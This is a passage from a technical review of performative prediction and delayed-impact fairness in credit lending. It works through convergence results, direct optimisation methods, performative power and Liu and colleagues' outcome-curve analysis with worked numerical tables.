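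If only the ranking matters, the bank can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. Hardt proves that, with positive feedback, the predictions then converge to the direction of the stable signal from any start except the exact opposite direction. Convergence is slow when the model's feedback outweighs the signal. If the signal contributes one tenth and the feedback nine tenths, the proof guarantees a 10 per cent reduction per round in the tangent of half the angle between the model and the signal. At that rate, halving the tangent takes about seven rounds, or seven years for a lender that retrains annually.

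The paper contains proofs but no experiments, and its result about ranking assumes that the feedback is equally strong for everyone. This seems doubtful in lending, because a higher interest rate probably harms a borrower with no savings more than one with plenty. Hardt also works out the case where the feedback strength b varies with x. Without a penalty, and with a = 1, the prediction for each type of borrower settles at s(x)/(1 − b(x)), provided that |b(x)| is always below 1 by some fixed margin. If two types have the same above-average underlying default risk, but b is 0 for one and 0.5 for the other, the prediction for the second, more vulnerable type settles twice as far above the average, and its default rate rises to match.

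## Minimising performative risk directly, and what that does to people

If repeated retraining converges, the lender gets a stable model, but that model may perform much worse than the performative optimum. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows when finding the optimum is tractable and proposes a method that first estimates how people respond to a model, then chooses a model with that response in mind. This doesn't settle whether a lender should aim for the optimum, because one way to lower performative risk is to change people so that they are easier to predict.

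### A stable model with the highest risk of all

Miller and colleagues give an example in which the only stable model is the worst one available. Every data point lies at z = εθ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθ·z + (γ/2)‖θ‖².

The loss is lower when the model points in the same direction as the data, and higher when the model is large. Replacing z with εθ gives

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)‖θ‖².

Each retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ, so retraining converges to θ = 0 when ε is below γ/β. But if ε is above γ/(2β), the bracket is negative and θ = 0 has the highest performative risk of any model. When ε is between these thresholds, retraining therefore converges to the worst model. That model's excess risk grows with the largest θ the lender may use, so it has no upper limit.

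The biased coin takes this form, with γ = β = 2 and an added constant of 1/4, if the credit file carries no information of its own (μ = 0). Suppose ε = 0.75 and θ lies between −1/2 and 1/2, which keeps the predictions between 0 and 1. The performative risk is then 1/4 − θ²/2. A bank that starts at θ = 1/2 predicts that all strong-file borrowers will repay and that no weak-file borrowers will. Because the predictions are largely self-fulfilling, 87.5 per cent of the strong-file borrowers and 12.5 per cent of the weak-file borrowers repay, and the loss is 0.125. Retraining gives θ = 0.375, which lowers the loss on the existing data to 0.109, but the loss rises to 0.180 once the bank deploys the new model and borrowers respond. Each later round also lowers the loss on the existing data but raises it after deployment, with the deployed loss approaching 0.25.

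At that point the bank gives everyone the same prediction, and half of each group repays. Performative risk is lowest at θ = 1/2 and θ = −1/2, where the bank treats a meaningless mark on the file as decisive and thereby causes it to determine who repays. Most people would surely prefer the model with the highest performative risk.

Every model can also be stable, in which case stability doesn't help choose between them. In another of the paper's examples, put in lending terms, the bank predicts a loss of θx on a loan with feature x, and actual losses vary randomly around an average of θx. Every θ is stable because the predictions are always right on average. The optimum is θ = 0, where nobody causes any loss.

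### When performative risk is convex

A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so a lender that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point. Performative risk can fail to be convex even if the loss is convex, because the parameters also determine the population. With a single parameter, the curvature of PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ) is the sum of three parts: the curvature of DPR(φ, θ) in θ, its curvature in φ, and twice a cross term, which measures how much changing the deployed model φ alters the slope in θ. In the example above, the three parts are γ, 0 and −2εβ. Their sum is negative once ε exceeds γ/(2β), even though the loss is strongly convex.

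The main theorem has four conditions. Three are the sensitivity, smoothness and strong convexity conditions from the convergence theorem, though smoothness is needed only in the data:

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖ for all θ, z and z′.

Strong convexity is needed only on average, over the data that any model θ₀ produces:

E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≥ E[ℓ(z; θ′)] + E[∇ℓ(z; θ′)]·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖², where z comes from D(θ₀), for all θ, θ′ and θ₀.

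The new condition is mixture dominance. For all θ, θ′ and θ₀, and every α between 0 and 1,

E[ℓ(z; θ₀)] with z from D(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) ≤ E[ℓ(z; θ₀)] with z from αD(θ) + (1 − α)D(θ′).

On the left side of the inequality, the lender deploys a blend of two models. On the right side, it pools the data that the two models produce separately. Every model θ₀ must have a loss no higher on the blend's data than on the pooled data. This is equivalent to DPR(φ, θ) being convex in φ.

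Under these conditions, PR(θ) − (λ/2)‖θ‖² is convex for λ = γ − 2εβ. Performative risk is therefore convex if ε ≤ γ/(2β), and strongly convex if ε is strictly below this limit. The example of the worst stable model meets all four conditions, so no higher limit would work in general. The limit is half the limit for retraining. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation, it is at most about 0.0135, at which applicants hardly respond.

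Miller and colleagues prove a stronger result for location-scale families, in which the model shifts and stretches a fixed population by amounts linear in θ:

z = (Σ₀ + Σ(θ))z₀ + μ₀ + Mθ.

Here z₀ is a draw from the fixed population, M sets the shift and Σ(θ) the stretch. Suppose that the loss is also γ_z-strongly convex in the data. Let m be the smallest shift, and s the smallest change in spread, that a θ of length 1 can cause. Then the result holds with

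λ = max{γ − β²/γ_z, γ − 2εβ + γ_z(m² + s²)}.

The added term can outweigh −2εβ, so performative risk may be convex no matter how strongly people respond. For example, if outcomes z are normally distributed around εθ and the loss is (z − θ)²/2, then all three constants are 1 and m = ε, so λ = (1 − ε)², which is never negative. Each round of retraining replaces θ with εθ, which diverges if ε is above 1, but the optimum is still easy to find.

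The stable model can be a poor one even with convexity. Suppose a higher prediction θ makes outcomes vary more, with a fixed mean c and a standard deviation of εθ. Retraining settles on θ = c after one round, whatever ε is. The optimum is c/(1 + ε²), and at ε = 1 the stable model has twice the optimum's performative risk.

The credit-scoring example is a location family because applicants shift their features in proportion to the scorer's weights. But logistic loss is not strongly convex in the features, so the stronger result does not apply.

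### Estimating the response first

The coin example shows how the two-stage method works. With μ = ε = 0.2, a bank that deploys θ = 0 finds that X(Y − 1/2) averages 0.2. After it deploys θ = 0.2, the average is 0.24. If the bank assumes that the response is a straight line, it can infer that the average is 0.2 + 0.2θ for every θ. It then puts this formula into the loss and minimises

1/4 + θ² − 2θ(0.2 + 0.2θ),

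which gives the optimum, θ = 1/3. A bank that retrains would have collected the same two datasets and gone on to settle at 0.25.

Miller and colleagues analyse the general method for location families with z = z₀ + Mθ, where the lender does not know M. In the first stage, the lender draws n models at random from a normal distribution, deploys each one, and records one data point for each. It estimates M by regressing the data on the models with ordinary least squares. It then deploys the model θ = 0 n times to collect baseline records, which are free of any response. In the second stage, it shifts each baseline record by the estimated Mθ to predict the population for any θ, and picks the θ with the lowest average loss, without deploying any more models.

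If the loss is well behaved and performative risk is strongly convex, this takes on the order of d/Δ samples to get within Δ of the lowest performative risk, where d is the number of parameters and the data have a similar number of dimensions. A generic derivative-free method, which estimates the slope by deploying slightly altered versions of the current model, needs on the order of d²/Δ² samples. Ignoring constants, for d = 11 and Δ = 0.01, the first approach needs 1,100 samples and the second needs about 1.2 million.

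The paper compares four methods, running each 50 times. Two are versions of stochastic gradient descent designed to find a stable model. The "greedy" version deploys after every sample, and the "lazy" version collects more samples before each deployment. The other two are the two-stage method and a derivative-free method.

In a simulated linear regression with 20 parameters, the model shifts everyone's outcome by the same amount, and ε measures the strength of that shift. At ε = 0.01, the gradient methods came close to the lowest performative risk. At ε = 100, they made no progress. The two-stage method still worked and needed about as few samples as at ε = 0.01. The derivative-free method also worked but became much slower.

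However, this failure, like the instability in the credit simulation, depends on having no constant term to absorb the common shift. Without one, exact retraining has an average excess loss of about 5,000 at ε = 100 and at most 0.00005 at ε = 0.01.

Miller and colleagues also used that credit simulation, running it with ε = 0.0001 and ε = 100. At ε = 0.0001, the two-stage method converged within a few thousand samples, while the derivative-free method had still not fully converged after a million. Both methods were clearly more accurate than the gradient methods. At ε = 100, where the theory gives no guarantee, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy. The gradient methods barely improved after 10,000 samples, and the derivative-free method never did much better than guessing, despite extensive tuning.

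The paper takes the result at ε = 0.0001 as evidence that stable models are much worse than optimal ones even when people hardly respond. This seems wrong. The experiment limits the weight vector to length 10, so the populations under any two models are at most 0.002 apart, and the loss changes by at most 10 per unit of movement. The stable model's performative risk can exceed the optimum's by no more than 0.02. For comparison, a model that gives everyone a 50 per cent risk has a loss of 0.69. A more likely explanation for the result is that the gradient methods had not yet reached the stable model.

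### What the other methods need to know

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) introduces *performative gradient descent*. The slope of performative risk is the sum of two parts, one from the model's effect on the loss and one from its effect on the population. Ordinary gradient methods use only the first. At the coin example's stable model, the first part is zero but the second is −0.1, so raising θ would reduce the risk.

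To estimate the missing part, the lender must know the statistical form of the data, such as a normal distribution whose mean depends on the model in an unknown way. It then compares the means estimated from past deployments to see how the mean changes with θ. This takes at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters. The convergence proof also assumes that performative risk is convex, and the version in the main text covers a single parameter and normally distributed data.

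All the tests use synthetic data. In a pricing problem with five goods, full retraining treats demand as fixed and stays at the highest allowed price for each good, while performative gradient descent finds prices that bring in more revenue. In a spam-filtering problem, it reduced performative risk by about 9 per cent compared with repeated gradient descent, and in a regression problem by more than a factor of ten. The method assumes that people respond immediately. A sequel, *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021), extends it to populations that take time to adapt.

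Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, drop the convexity assumption altogether. They adapt methods for bandit problems, in which a gambler must find the best of many slot machines by playing them. A lender learns more from each trial than the gambler does, because it can use the data from one deployed model φ to calculate the loss of every other model θ on that population. If it also knows ε and the loss's Lipschitz constant L, it can bound the risk of models it has never deployed:

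DPR(φ, θ) − Lε‖θ − φ‖ ≤ PR(θ) ≤ DPR(φ, θ) + Lε‖θ − φ‖.

The bank can discard any model whose lower bound is above the lowest upper bound found so far. In the coin example with μ = ε = 0.2 and θ between 0 and 1, 0.4 is a valid value for Lε. If the bank has deployed only the stable model, 0.25, the lower bound for any θ is 0.1875 + (θ − 0.25)² − 0.4|θ − 0.25|, and the lowest upper bound is 0.1875. The bank can therefore rule out every θ above 0.65 without testing any of them on borrowers.

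Jagadeesan and colleagues measure the search's regret, which is the excess performative risk summed over all deployments. Average regret falls towards zero, but possibly very slowly. The leading term in the guarantee for the final model shrinks as T^(−1/(d+2)), where T is the number of deployments and d is an effective dimension. This dimension is small if few models come near the optimum and can be as large as the number of parameters. With d = 11, halving the excess risk could take 8,192 times as many deployments. Regret grows only as √T if the lender knows that the response is a linear shift.

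Zhao (2022), in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*, objects that such a search has to explore the whole range of models, which is often infeasible in practice. Zhao studies methods that reduce the risk step by step, and replaces strong convexity with a weaker condition that compares each model only with the one that best fits the data the optimum produces. If the curvature in this sense is κ, performative risk is weakly convex when ε ≤ κ/(2β). But the theorem also assumes that the optimum is itself stable, which removes the conflict between stability and optimality that made direct optimisation attractive. More practically, Zhao suggests retraining first and then searching from the stable model, if there is reason to think that the optimum is nearby.

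| Approach | What the lender must know or assume | Deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative-free search | Performative risk is convex | Many small variations on the current model; samples grow as d²/Δ² |
| Two-stage method (Miller and colleagues) | Data shift linearly with the model; performative risk is strongly convex | Many random models and a baseline; samples grow as d/Δ |
| Performative gradient descent (Izzo and colleagues) | Statistical form of the data; performative risk is convex | At least one per parameter, then one per step |
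| Bandit search (Jagadeesan and colleagues) | Bounds on ε and L; no convexity | Exponential in the number of parameters at worst |
| Descent under weaker convexity (Zhao) | Mixture dominance and curvature around the optimum, which must also be stable | No count given |

### How the optimum changes a population

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, compare a forecaster who minimises performative risk with a naive one who predicts the rate last observed. Their population has no features, only a yes-or-no outcome. In lending terms, let the repayment rate be 1/2 + s if predictions have no influence, let the lender predict 1/2 + θ, and let the resulting rate be 1/2 + p, where

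p = rθ + (1 − |r|)s.

The number r is the strength of the response. It is positive if predictions are self-fulfilling and negative if they are self-negating. Under squared error the loss is 1/4 + θ² − 2θp, which is lowest at

θ = (1 − |r|)s/(1 − 2r),

provided that r is below 1/2 and the prediction stays between 0 and 1. The naive forecaster predicts θ = s.

The table applies these formulas to two groups that the lender scores separately. Without any influence, 70 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B would repay.

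| Response | Forecaster | Group A: predicted, actual | Group B: predicted, actual | Actual gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling, r = 0.3 | Naive | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 40 |
| Self-fulfilling, r = 0.3 | Minimises performative risk | 85%, 74.5% | 15%, 25.5% | 49 |
| Self-negating, r = −0.3 | Naive | 70%, 58% | 30%, 42% | 16 |
| Self-negating, r = −0.3 | Minimises performative risk | 58.8%, 61.4% | 41.3%, 38.6% | 23 |

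With self-fulfilling predictions, the naive forecaster is accurate and changes nothing. Minimising performative risk distorts the predictions and moves both groups away from 50 per cent, because outcomes are then less uncertain. With self-negating predictions, Tsoy and colleagues find that minimising performative risk shifts the population less than the naive method does. For group B that shift is an improvement, so the group gains less when the lender minimises performative risk. In both cases, minimising performative risk leaves a wider gap between the groups than the naive method does.

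When the response is strong (r is 1/2 or more), the best prediction is 100 per cent for any group with a natural repayment rate above 50 per cent and zero for any group below it. At r = 1/2, two groups with natural repayment rates of 51 and 49 per cent end up with actual rates of 75.5 and 24.5 per cent.

Tsoy and colleagues also study forecasters who update indefinitely. The naive forecaster's error vanishes in the long run, while that of a forecaster who minimises performative risk persists. With little data, the naive forecaster can even have lower expected performative risk, because the other forecaster relies on a noisy estimate of the starting rate.

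A shift in outcomes may be welcome even if the prediction that causes it is misleading. In one of the paper's examples, a company overstates how well its drug works. More patients recover through the placebo effect, but the inflated figure makes it harder to find the best drug on the market. The results assume a linear response and a single yes-or-no outcome, and the paper has no evidence from actual patients or borrowers. The incentive to reduce uncertainty applies more widely, because many other losses also split into error and uncertainty.

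### How far a firm can steer people

A lender can gain from steering only if people respond to it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this ability. Let z(u) be person u's current data, and let z_f(u) be the data that u would have if the firm took action f, such as deploying a certain model. The firm's performative power is

P = sup over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

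Performative power is the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause through any action available to it. An investigator chooses which people, actions and data to include, and how to measure distance. The definition does not depend on prices, market shares or assumptions about the firm's aims. An experiment that measures the effect of one action gives a lower bound on performative power.

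Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's power limits how much it can gain by anticipating people's responses. If a lender trains on the current population, deploying any model moves people by at most P on average, which changes that model's loss by at most LP. The model that fits current data best may do worse once deployed than it did on that data, by up to LP, and the optimum may do better by up to LP, so finding the optimum gains the lender at most 2LP. A lender with little power can therefore fit the data it has, much as a small seller takes the market price as given. The choice between stability and optimality matters mainly for lenders with a lot of power.

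In their model of applicants who alter their features, power depends on how much people will put up with. A monopolist can make people spend up to the full value of the service on meeting its criteria, and it has the most power if it can set different criteria for each person. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, neither may have any power, because people who dislike one firm's criteria go to the other. By this reasoning, borrowers with only one willing lender are the easiest to steer. Power does not measure harm, since a lender whose advice helps many borrowers repay also has a lot of power.

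### Putting welfare into the objective

Defenders of direct optimisation can reply that steering is only as bad as the objective behind it. Hardt and colleagues note that the distinction between learning and steering applies to any objective, not only accuracy. Miller and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on the population that the model produces, for example to keep the average default rate low:

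PR′(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ) + (z − z*)·Q(z − z*)], where z comes from D(θ).

Here z* is the desired outcome, and the matrix Q sets how heavily the penalty weights each departure from it. Under their conditions for location-scale families, adding this penalty, or any other convex function of the data, keeps performative risk convex.

A lender cannot use retraining to pursue a goal such as reducing defaults. On a fixed dataset, a penalty for defaults is the same for every model, so adding it changes neither which model fits best nor which models are stable. A lender that wants its model to reduce defaults has to anticipate how people will respond to it. This is a good argument against treating stability as the safe choice.

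But the result depends on which welfare objective the lender chooses. If the lender adds 0.4 to the loss for every default in the self-fulfilling case in the table, with r = 0.3, the repayment rate rises from 25.5 to 30 per cent in group B and from 74.5 to 79 per cent in group A. The gap between the groups is still 49 points, because the penalty raises both rates equally. To narrow the gap, the lender would have to penalise it explicitly. The lender also now predicts that everyone in group A will repay, when 21 per cent will not. If it uses that prediction to decide how much to lend them, it may cause new defaults that this calculation leaves out.

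### Learning the response on real applicants

Minimising performative risk directly still requires learning how people respond to the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that finding the optimum generally requires exploring the whole distribution map, even if the map is very smooth. In lending, this means using poor models to make decisions about real people. The two-stage method draws its trial models from a distribution in which every set of weights is as likely as its opposite, so the lender is as likely to deploy a model that ranks applicants backwards as one that ranks them well. With the backwards model, the lender would refuse people who could repay and lend to people who could not. The baseline model, with all its weights at zero, gives everyone the same score.

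The sample counts also understate the time involved. The simulations let each applicant respond immediately to a model that the lender may use only once. Real applicants would need to find out what a new model rewards and then change their finances, which could take months for each deployment. Bandit search avoids some bad models only if the lender already has a reliable bound on ε, and getting one would require evidence about how people respond. A lender with an accurate simulation of its applicants could try the poor models in the simulation instead, as some of the reinforcement-learning studies of lending do.

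Past retraining already provides some variation, but this variation shrinks as the model settles. In the coin example, the deployments at θ = 0 and θ = 0.2 produce averages that differ by 0.04, and about 250 borrowers under each model are enough to reduce the random error to that size. Three rounds later, the bank is comparing θ = 0.248 with θ = 0.2496. The averages now differ by 0.00032, and reducing the random error to that size takes more than three million borrowers under each model.

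## Credit scores one step later: when a fair lending rule harms the group it protects

A lender can try to protect a disadvantaged group with a fairness criterion, such as demographic parity or equal opportunity. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) measure the group's welfare by its average credit score after its members have repaid or defaulted. They show that a bank obeying either criterion can lower that average, even where a bank that simply maximised profit would have raised it. A loan raises the score of a borrower who repays and lowers the score of one who defaults, so the average can fall if the criterion leads the bank to lend to too many people who default.

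### Scores, thresholds and the expected change

Suppose there are two groups, A and B, and A is disadvantaged. The score distribution π_A(x) is the share of group A with credit score x. The bank's policy τ_A(x) is the chance that it accepts a member of group A with that score. Under a threshold policy, the bank accepts everyone above a cut-off score, rejects everyone below it, and may choose randomly among people exactly at the cut-off. The cut-off can differ between groups, though Liu and colleagues note that different cut-offs may face legal challenges.

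Let ρ(x) be the chance that a person with score x would repay. The bank earns u₊ on a repaid loan and has a negative return, u₋, on a default. Its expected profit on a loan is

u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x)).

The borrower's score changes by c₊ after repayment and by c₋, also negative, after a default. The expected change is

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)).

Refused applicants keep their scores. The expected change in the group's mean score is therefore

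Δμ_A = Σ π_A(x) τ_A(x) Δ(x), summed over all scores x.

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues assume that repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score, that default subtracts 150, and that a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns. If the borrower repays with probability ρ, the expected score change is 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150, which is zero at ρ = 2/3. The bank's expected profit, in units of what a repaid loan earns, is ρ − 4(1 − ρ) = 5ρ − 4, which is zero at ρ = 0.8. A loan to a borrower with ρ between 2/3 and 0.8 therefore loses the bank money on average but raises the borrower's expected score.

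Liu and colleagues assume more generally that any loan with a positive expected profit also has a positive expected score change. They justify this by noting that a bank loses the amount lent in a default but earns only the interest when the borrower repays. Under this assumption, a profit-maximising bank cannot lower a group's mean score, because the expected score change is positive for everyone it accepts.

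### The outcome curve

The outcome curve plots Δμ_A against the share of the group that the bank accepts, starting with the highest scores. Its slope at any point is Δ(x) for the next person in line. As the bank accepts more people, it reaches lower scores, so the slope falls and the curve is shaped like a hill. With the numbers above, the curve peaks where the next person's repayment chance is 2/3.

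The table follows an invented group A, made up of five equal parts with different repayment chances.

| Repayment chance of the next fifth | Bank's expected profit per loan | Borrower's expected score change | Change in group mean after accepting this fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.50 | +52.5 | +10.50 |
| 75% | −0.25 | +18.75 | +14.25 |
| 60% | −1.00 | −15 | +11.25 |
| 40% | −2.00 | −60 | −0.75 |
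| 20% | −3.00 | −105 | −21.75 |

A bank that maximises profit accepts only the top fifth, which raises the group's mean score by 10.5 points. Liu and colleagues use this result as the benchmark and divide the curve into regions:

- **Improvement:** the mean rises by more than it would under profit maximisation. In the example, this happens at acceptance rates between 20 and 61 per cent, with the peak at 40.
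- **Relative harm:** the mean rises by less than it would under profit maximisation. This happens between 61 and 79 per cent, and also below 20 per cent, where the bank refuses people who would have gained.
- **Active harm:** the mean falls. This happens above 79 per cent.

Each loan to someone with a repayment chance below 2/3 lowers the group's mean score, but the mean can still rise overall because safer borrowers gain points. In the example, borrowers in the third fifth lose an average of 15 points, yet lending to them still leaves the group better off than profit maximisation does.

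### When each rule lends too much or too little

Under demographic parity, the bank picks the single acceptance rate that is most profitable across both groups. Let g_A and g_B be the groups' shares of the population, and x_A and x_B their cut-off scores. The bank raises the common acceptance rate until

g_A u(x_A) + g_B u(x_B) = 0.

Under demographic parity, the bank accepts losses on additional loans to group A as long as the matching loans to group B earn more than it loses. If group A is small, those losses hardly affect the bank's total profit, and the common approval rate ends up near the one it would have chosen for group B alone. Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity causes active harm if group A is small enough and if applying group B's profit-maximising approval rate to group A would lower group A's mean score.

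Suppose in the example that 80 per cent of group B each have a 95 per cent chance of repaying, and the rest each have a 50 per cent chance. The bank would then choose to accept 80 per cent of group B. The table shows what happens to group A for two population shares.

| Rule | Accepted from A, if A is 18% of the population | Change in A's mean | Accepted from A, if A is 50% | Change in A's mean |
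|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximisation | 20% | +10.50 | 20% | +10.50 |
| Equal opportunity | 73% | +3.19 | 40% | +14.25 |
| Demographic parity | 80% | −0.75 | 40% | +14.25 |

When group A is small, equal opportunity causes it relative harm and demographic parity causes it active harm. When the groups are the same size, both rules bring group A to the top of its outcome curve, but part of the adjustment is then made to group B's acceptance rate. Demographic parity halves that rate to 40 per cent and cuts group B's mean gain from 51 points to 25.5.

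Under demographic parity, a bank never lends less to group A than it would if it maximised profit, provided that the profit-maximising bank accepts a smaller share of A than of B. Under equal opportunity, it can lend less if the profit-maximising bank accepts a smaller share of A overall but a larger share of the people in A who would repay than of those in B. Liu and colleagues attribute this pattern to high inequality within group A. Suppose 30 per cent of group A have a 95 per cent chance of repaying and the rest have a 5 per cent chance, while half of group B have an 85 per cent chance and half have a 70 per cent chance. To maximise profit, the bank accepts 30 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B, which includes 89 per cent of the people in A who would repay and 55 per cent of those in B. If A is again 18 per cent of the population, the bank loses the least profit by equalising these two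 rates through turning away good borrowers from A. Group A's acceptance rate then falls to 18 per cent, and its mean score gain falls from 19.1 points to 11.8.

Neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity is always better for group A. Liu and colleagues show that, for some range of population shares, demographic parity lowers group A's mean score while equal opportunity raises it under three conditions: the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but A's is lower, the probability of repayment rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone in group A who scores above the group's mean would raise that mean.

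The case for both criteria is stronger if the bank underestimates group A's scores. It then lends to too few of the group's members under every rule, so there is more room for additional lending to help.

A bank can also apply a criterion less strictly, by penalising the gap in acceptance rates instead of closing it completely. In the example with the small group A, a moderate penalty makes the bank accept 40 per cent of A and 80 per cent of B, which is the best result for both groups. Liu and colleagues also propose a more direct rule that maximises group A's mean score subject to a limit on lost profit. If the limit allows, this rule also accepts 40 per cent of group A, at a cost of under 2 per cent of the bank's total profit, whereas full demographic parity costs 23 per cent and leaves group A worse off. However, the direct rule requires the bank to know how loans change scores. *Enforcing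 Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training algorithm for a bank that has to learn this from data. The algorithm keeps the probability of returning a model with an unfair delayed impact below a level that the user sets.

### The FICO data

Liu and colleagues tested their model on the TransUnion scores used in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The scores run from 300 to 850. They compare Black borrowers, weighted at 18 per cent of the population, with white non-Hispanic borrowers, weighted at 82 per cent. They count anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months as defaulting, and they estimate repayment chances separately for each group.

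*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) sorts the FICO scores into ten classes and reports that almost half of Black borrowers are in the lowest two, while white borrowers are spread almost evenly across all ten. To accept both groups at the same rate, the bank therefore has to accept Black applicants with low scores.

When a default costs the bank four times what a repayment earns, demographic parity actively harms Black borrowers by lowering their mean score. Profit maximisation and equal opportunity have similar effects on that score, and neither lowers it. When a default costs ten times what a repayment earns, none of the rules causes active harm. A profit-maximising bank then lends only to people with a repayment chance above 91 per cent, so its acceptance rate is lower even under demographic parity. The same happens in the invented example with the small group A. At the ten-to-one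 ratio, profit maximisation accepts nobody from group A, while demographic parity accepts 40 per cent, which is exactly the best rate for the group.

The score distributions are real, but nobody in the experiment received a loan. Liu and colleagues estimate the chance of repaying a new loan from a default label that describes how people handled debts on any of their accounts. They also chose the 75-point gain and 150-point loss themselves.

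*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) used the same data to simulate a well-meaning credit bureau that raises all scores below 600 to 600. If the bank's cut-off for Black applicants is below 600, their average outcome gets worse, because the raised scores qualify people for loans they are unlikely to repay. This change affects the bank's profit more under demographic parity than under equal opportunity, because the bank makes more of these loans under demographic parity.

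### The lending model as a distribution map

Liu and colleagues' model is a distribution map in which the lending policy τ takes the place of θ. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, write the map out person by person. With the numbers above, a person with score x moves to

- x + 75 if the bank accepts her and she repays,
- x − 150 if the bank accepts her and she defaults,
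- x if the bank refuses her.

Each person then gets a new outcome, drawn using the repayment probability at her new score. The resulting population is D(τ). A small change in the cut-off affects only people whose scores lie between the old and new cut-offs, and it moves each of their scores by at most 150 points. The earth mover's distance between the two score distributions is therefore at most 150 times the share of people in between.

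Kehrenberg and colleagues use a simpler version, which moves each accepted person's score by its expected change. The group's mean score is the same as in the original, but the scores are distributed differently. For example, at a repayment chance of 0.8, everyone in the simpler version gains 30 points. In the original, four in five gain 75 points and one in five loses 150, and the bank may refuse some of those who lost points when they next apply.

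Hardt and Mendler-Dünner classify delayed impact as an instance of performative prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues think Liu and colleagues' model is incomplete because the bank chooses its policy using only the original population and ignores its profit on the new one. They also equate delayed impact with an equilibrium, which seems wrong for a model that stops after one step. Scores would generally keep moving if the bank lent again, as they do in later simulations with many rounds.

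Retraining would not change a profit-maximising bank's cut-off. Lending changes how many people have each score, but under the model's assumptions, the chance of repayment at a given score stays the same. The bank therefore breaks even at the same score as before, and its policy is performatively stable.

The break-even cutoff is not the performative optimum, however. Suppose a borrower at the cutoff has a repayment chance of 0.8, and repaying would add 75 points to her score and raise that chance to 0.88. The bank expects no profit on the present loan. But if she repays, she returns as a customer worth 5 × 0.88 − 4 = 0.4, and since the chance of that is 80 per cent, the loan has an expected future value of 0.32. If she defaults, the bank refuses her next time and loses nothing more. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, as long as repayment raises scores, a bank earns more on the population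 its lending creates if it lends slightly below break-even. In this case, anticipating the response benefits both the bank and its borrowers.

This depends on how the bank measures its loss. Valdrighi and colleagues also consider a bank that measures loss by counting errors, including refusals of people who would have repaid. In an extreme test on the FICO data, scores fall by 150 after a default and never rise. Giving more weight to fairness then makes the bank lend to more Black applicants who are likely to default. Their average chance of repaying falls, but the bank's measured accuracy improves because many of them end up with scores so low that refusing them counts as correct. As in the earlier examples of steering, the bank's loss falls because people's outcomes become easier to predict.

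The cut-offs for demographic parity depend on both groups' score distributions, so they can stop producing equal acceptance rates after one round. In the example with the small group A, the bank accepts 80 per cent of each group, and defaulters make up 27 per cent of group A and 4 per cent of group B. If every defaulter dropped below the cut-off, the same cut-offs would accept 53 per cent of A and 76 per cent of B in the next round.

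### How much depends on the assumed gains and losses

Liu and colleagues' finding of harm depends on how much repayment, default and refusal change a borrower's score. If refusal changes it by r, a loan leaves the applicant with a higher expected score than a refusal does when her repayment chance is above

(r − c₋)/(c₊ − c₋).

| Repayment | Default | Refusal | Loan beats refusal above a repayment chance of |
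|---|---|---|---|
| +37.5 | −150 | 0 | 80% |
| +75 | −150 | 0 | 67% |
| +150 | −150 | 0 | 50% |
| +75 | −150 | −50 | 44% |
| +75 | −74 | 0 | 50% |

With a gain of 37.5, the borrower's break-even point is the same as the bank's, so any lending below the bank's cut-off lowers the group's mean score. With a gain of 150, the bank can lend much further below its cut-off before it harms the group.

The assumption about refusals matters just as much. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refused application can lower a credit score, but they consider the effect small compared with that of a default. Creager and colleagues object that going without a loan may cause further financial problems. If each refusal lowered the applicant's score by 50 points in the invented example, with group A at 18 per cent of the population, the group's mean score would fall by 29.5 points under profit maximisation and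 by 10.75 under demographic parity. Demographic parity, which caused active harm under the earlier assumption, would then be much the better rule for group A, although the bank's decisions would be the same.

In New York Fed (2025) data on student loan borrowers who became delinquent in early 2025, credit scores fell by an average of 177 points for those who started above 720, 140 for those between 620 and 719, and 74 for those who started lower, according to Fox Business' *Student loan delinquencies surge, sending credit scores plunging for borrowers*. An assumed loss of 150 points is therefore realistic for people with good scores but about double the average loss for those with low scores, who are the people a fairness criterion is most likely to bring in. The last row of the table uses the smaller loss. Student loans may not be typical, though, and these figures do not show how much repayment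 would have raised anyone's score. A lower credit score is also only part of the harm, because a borrower who defaults may still owe the money.

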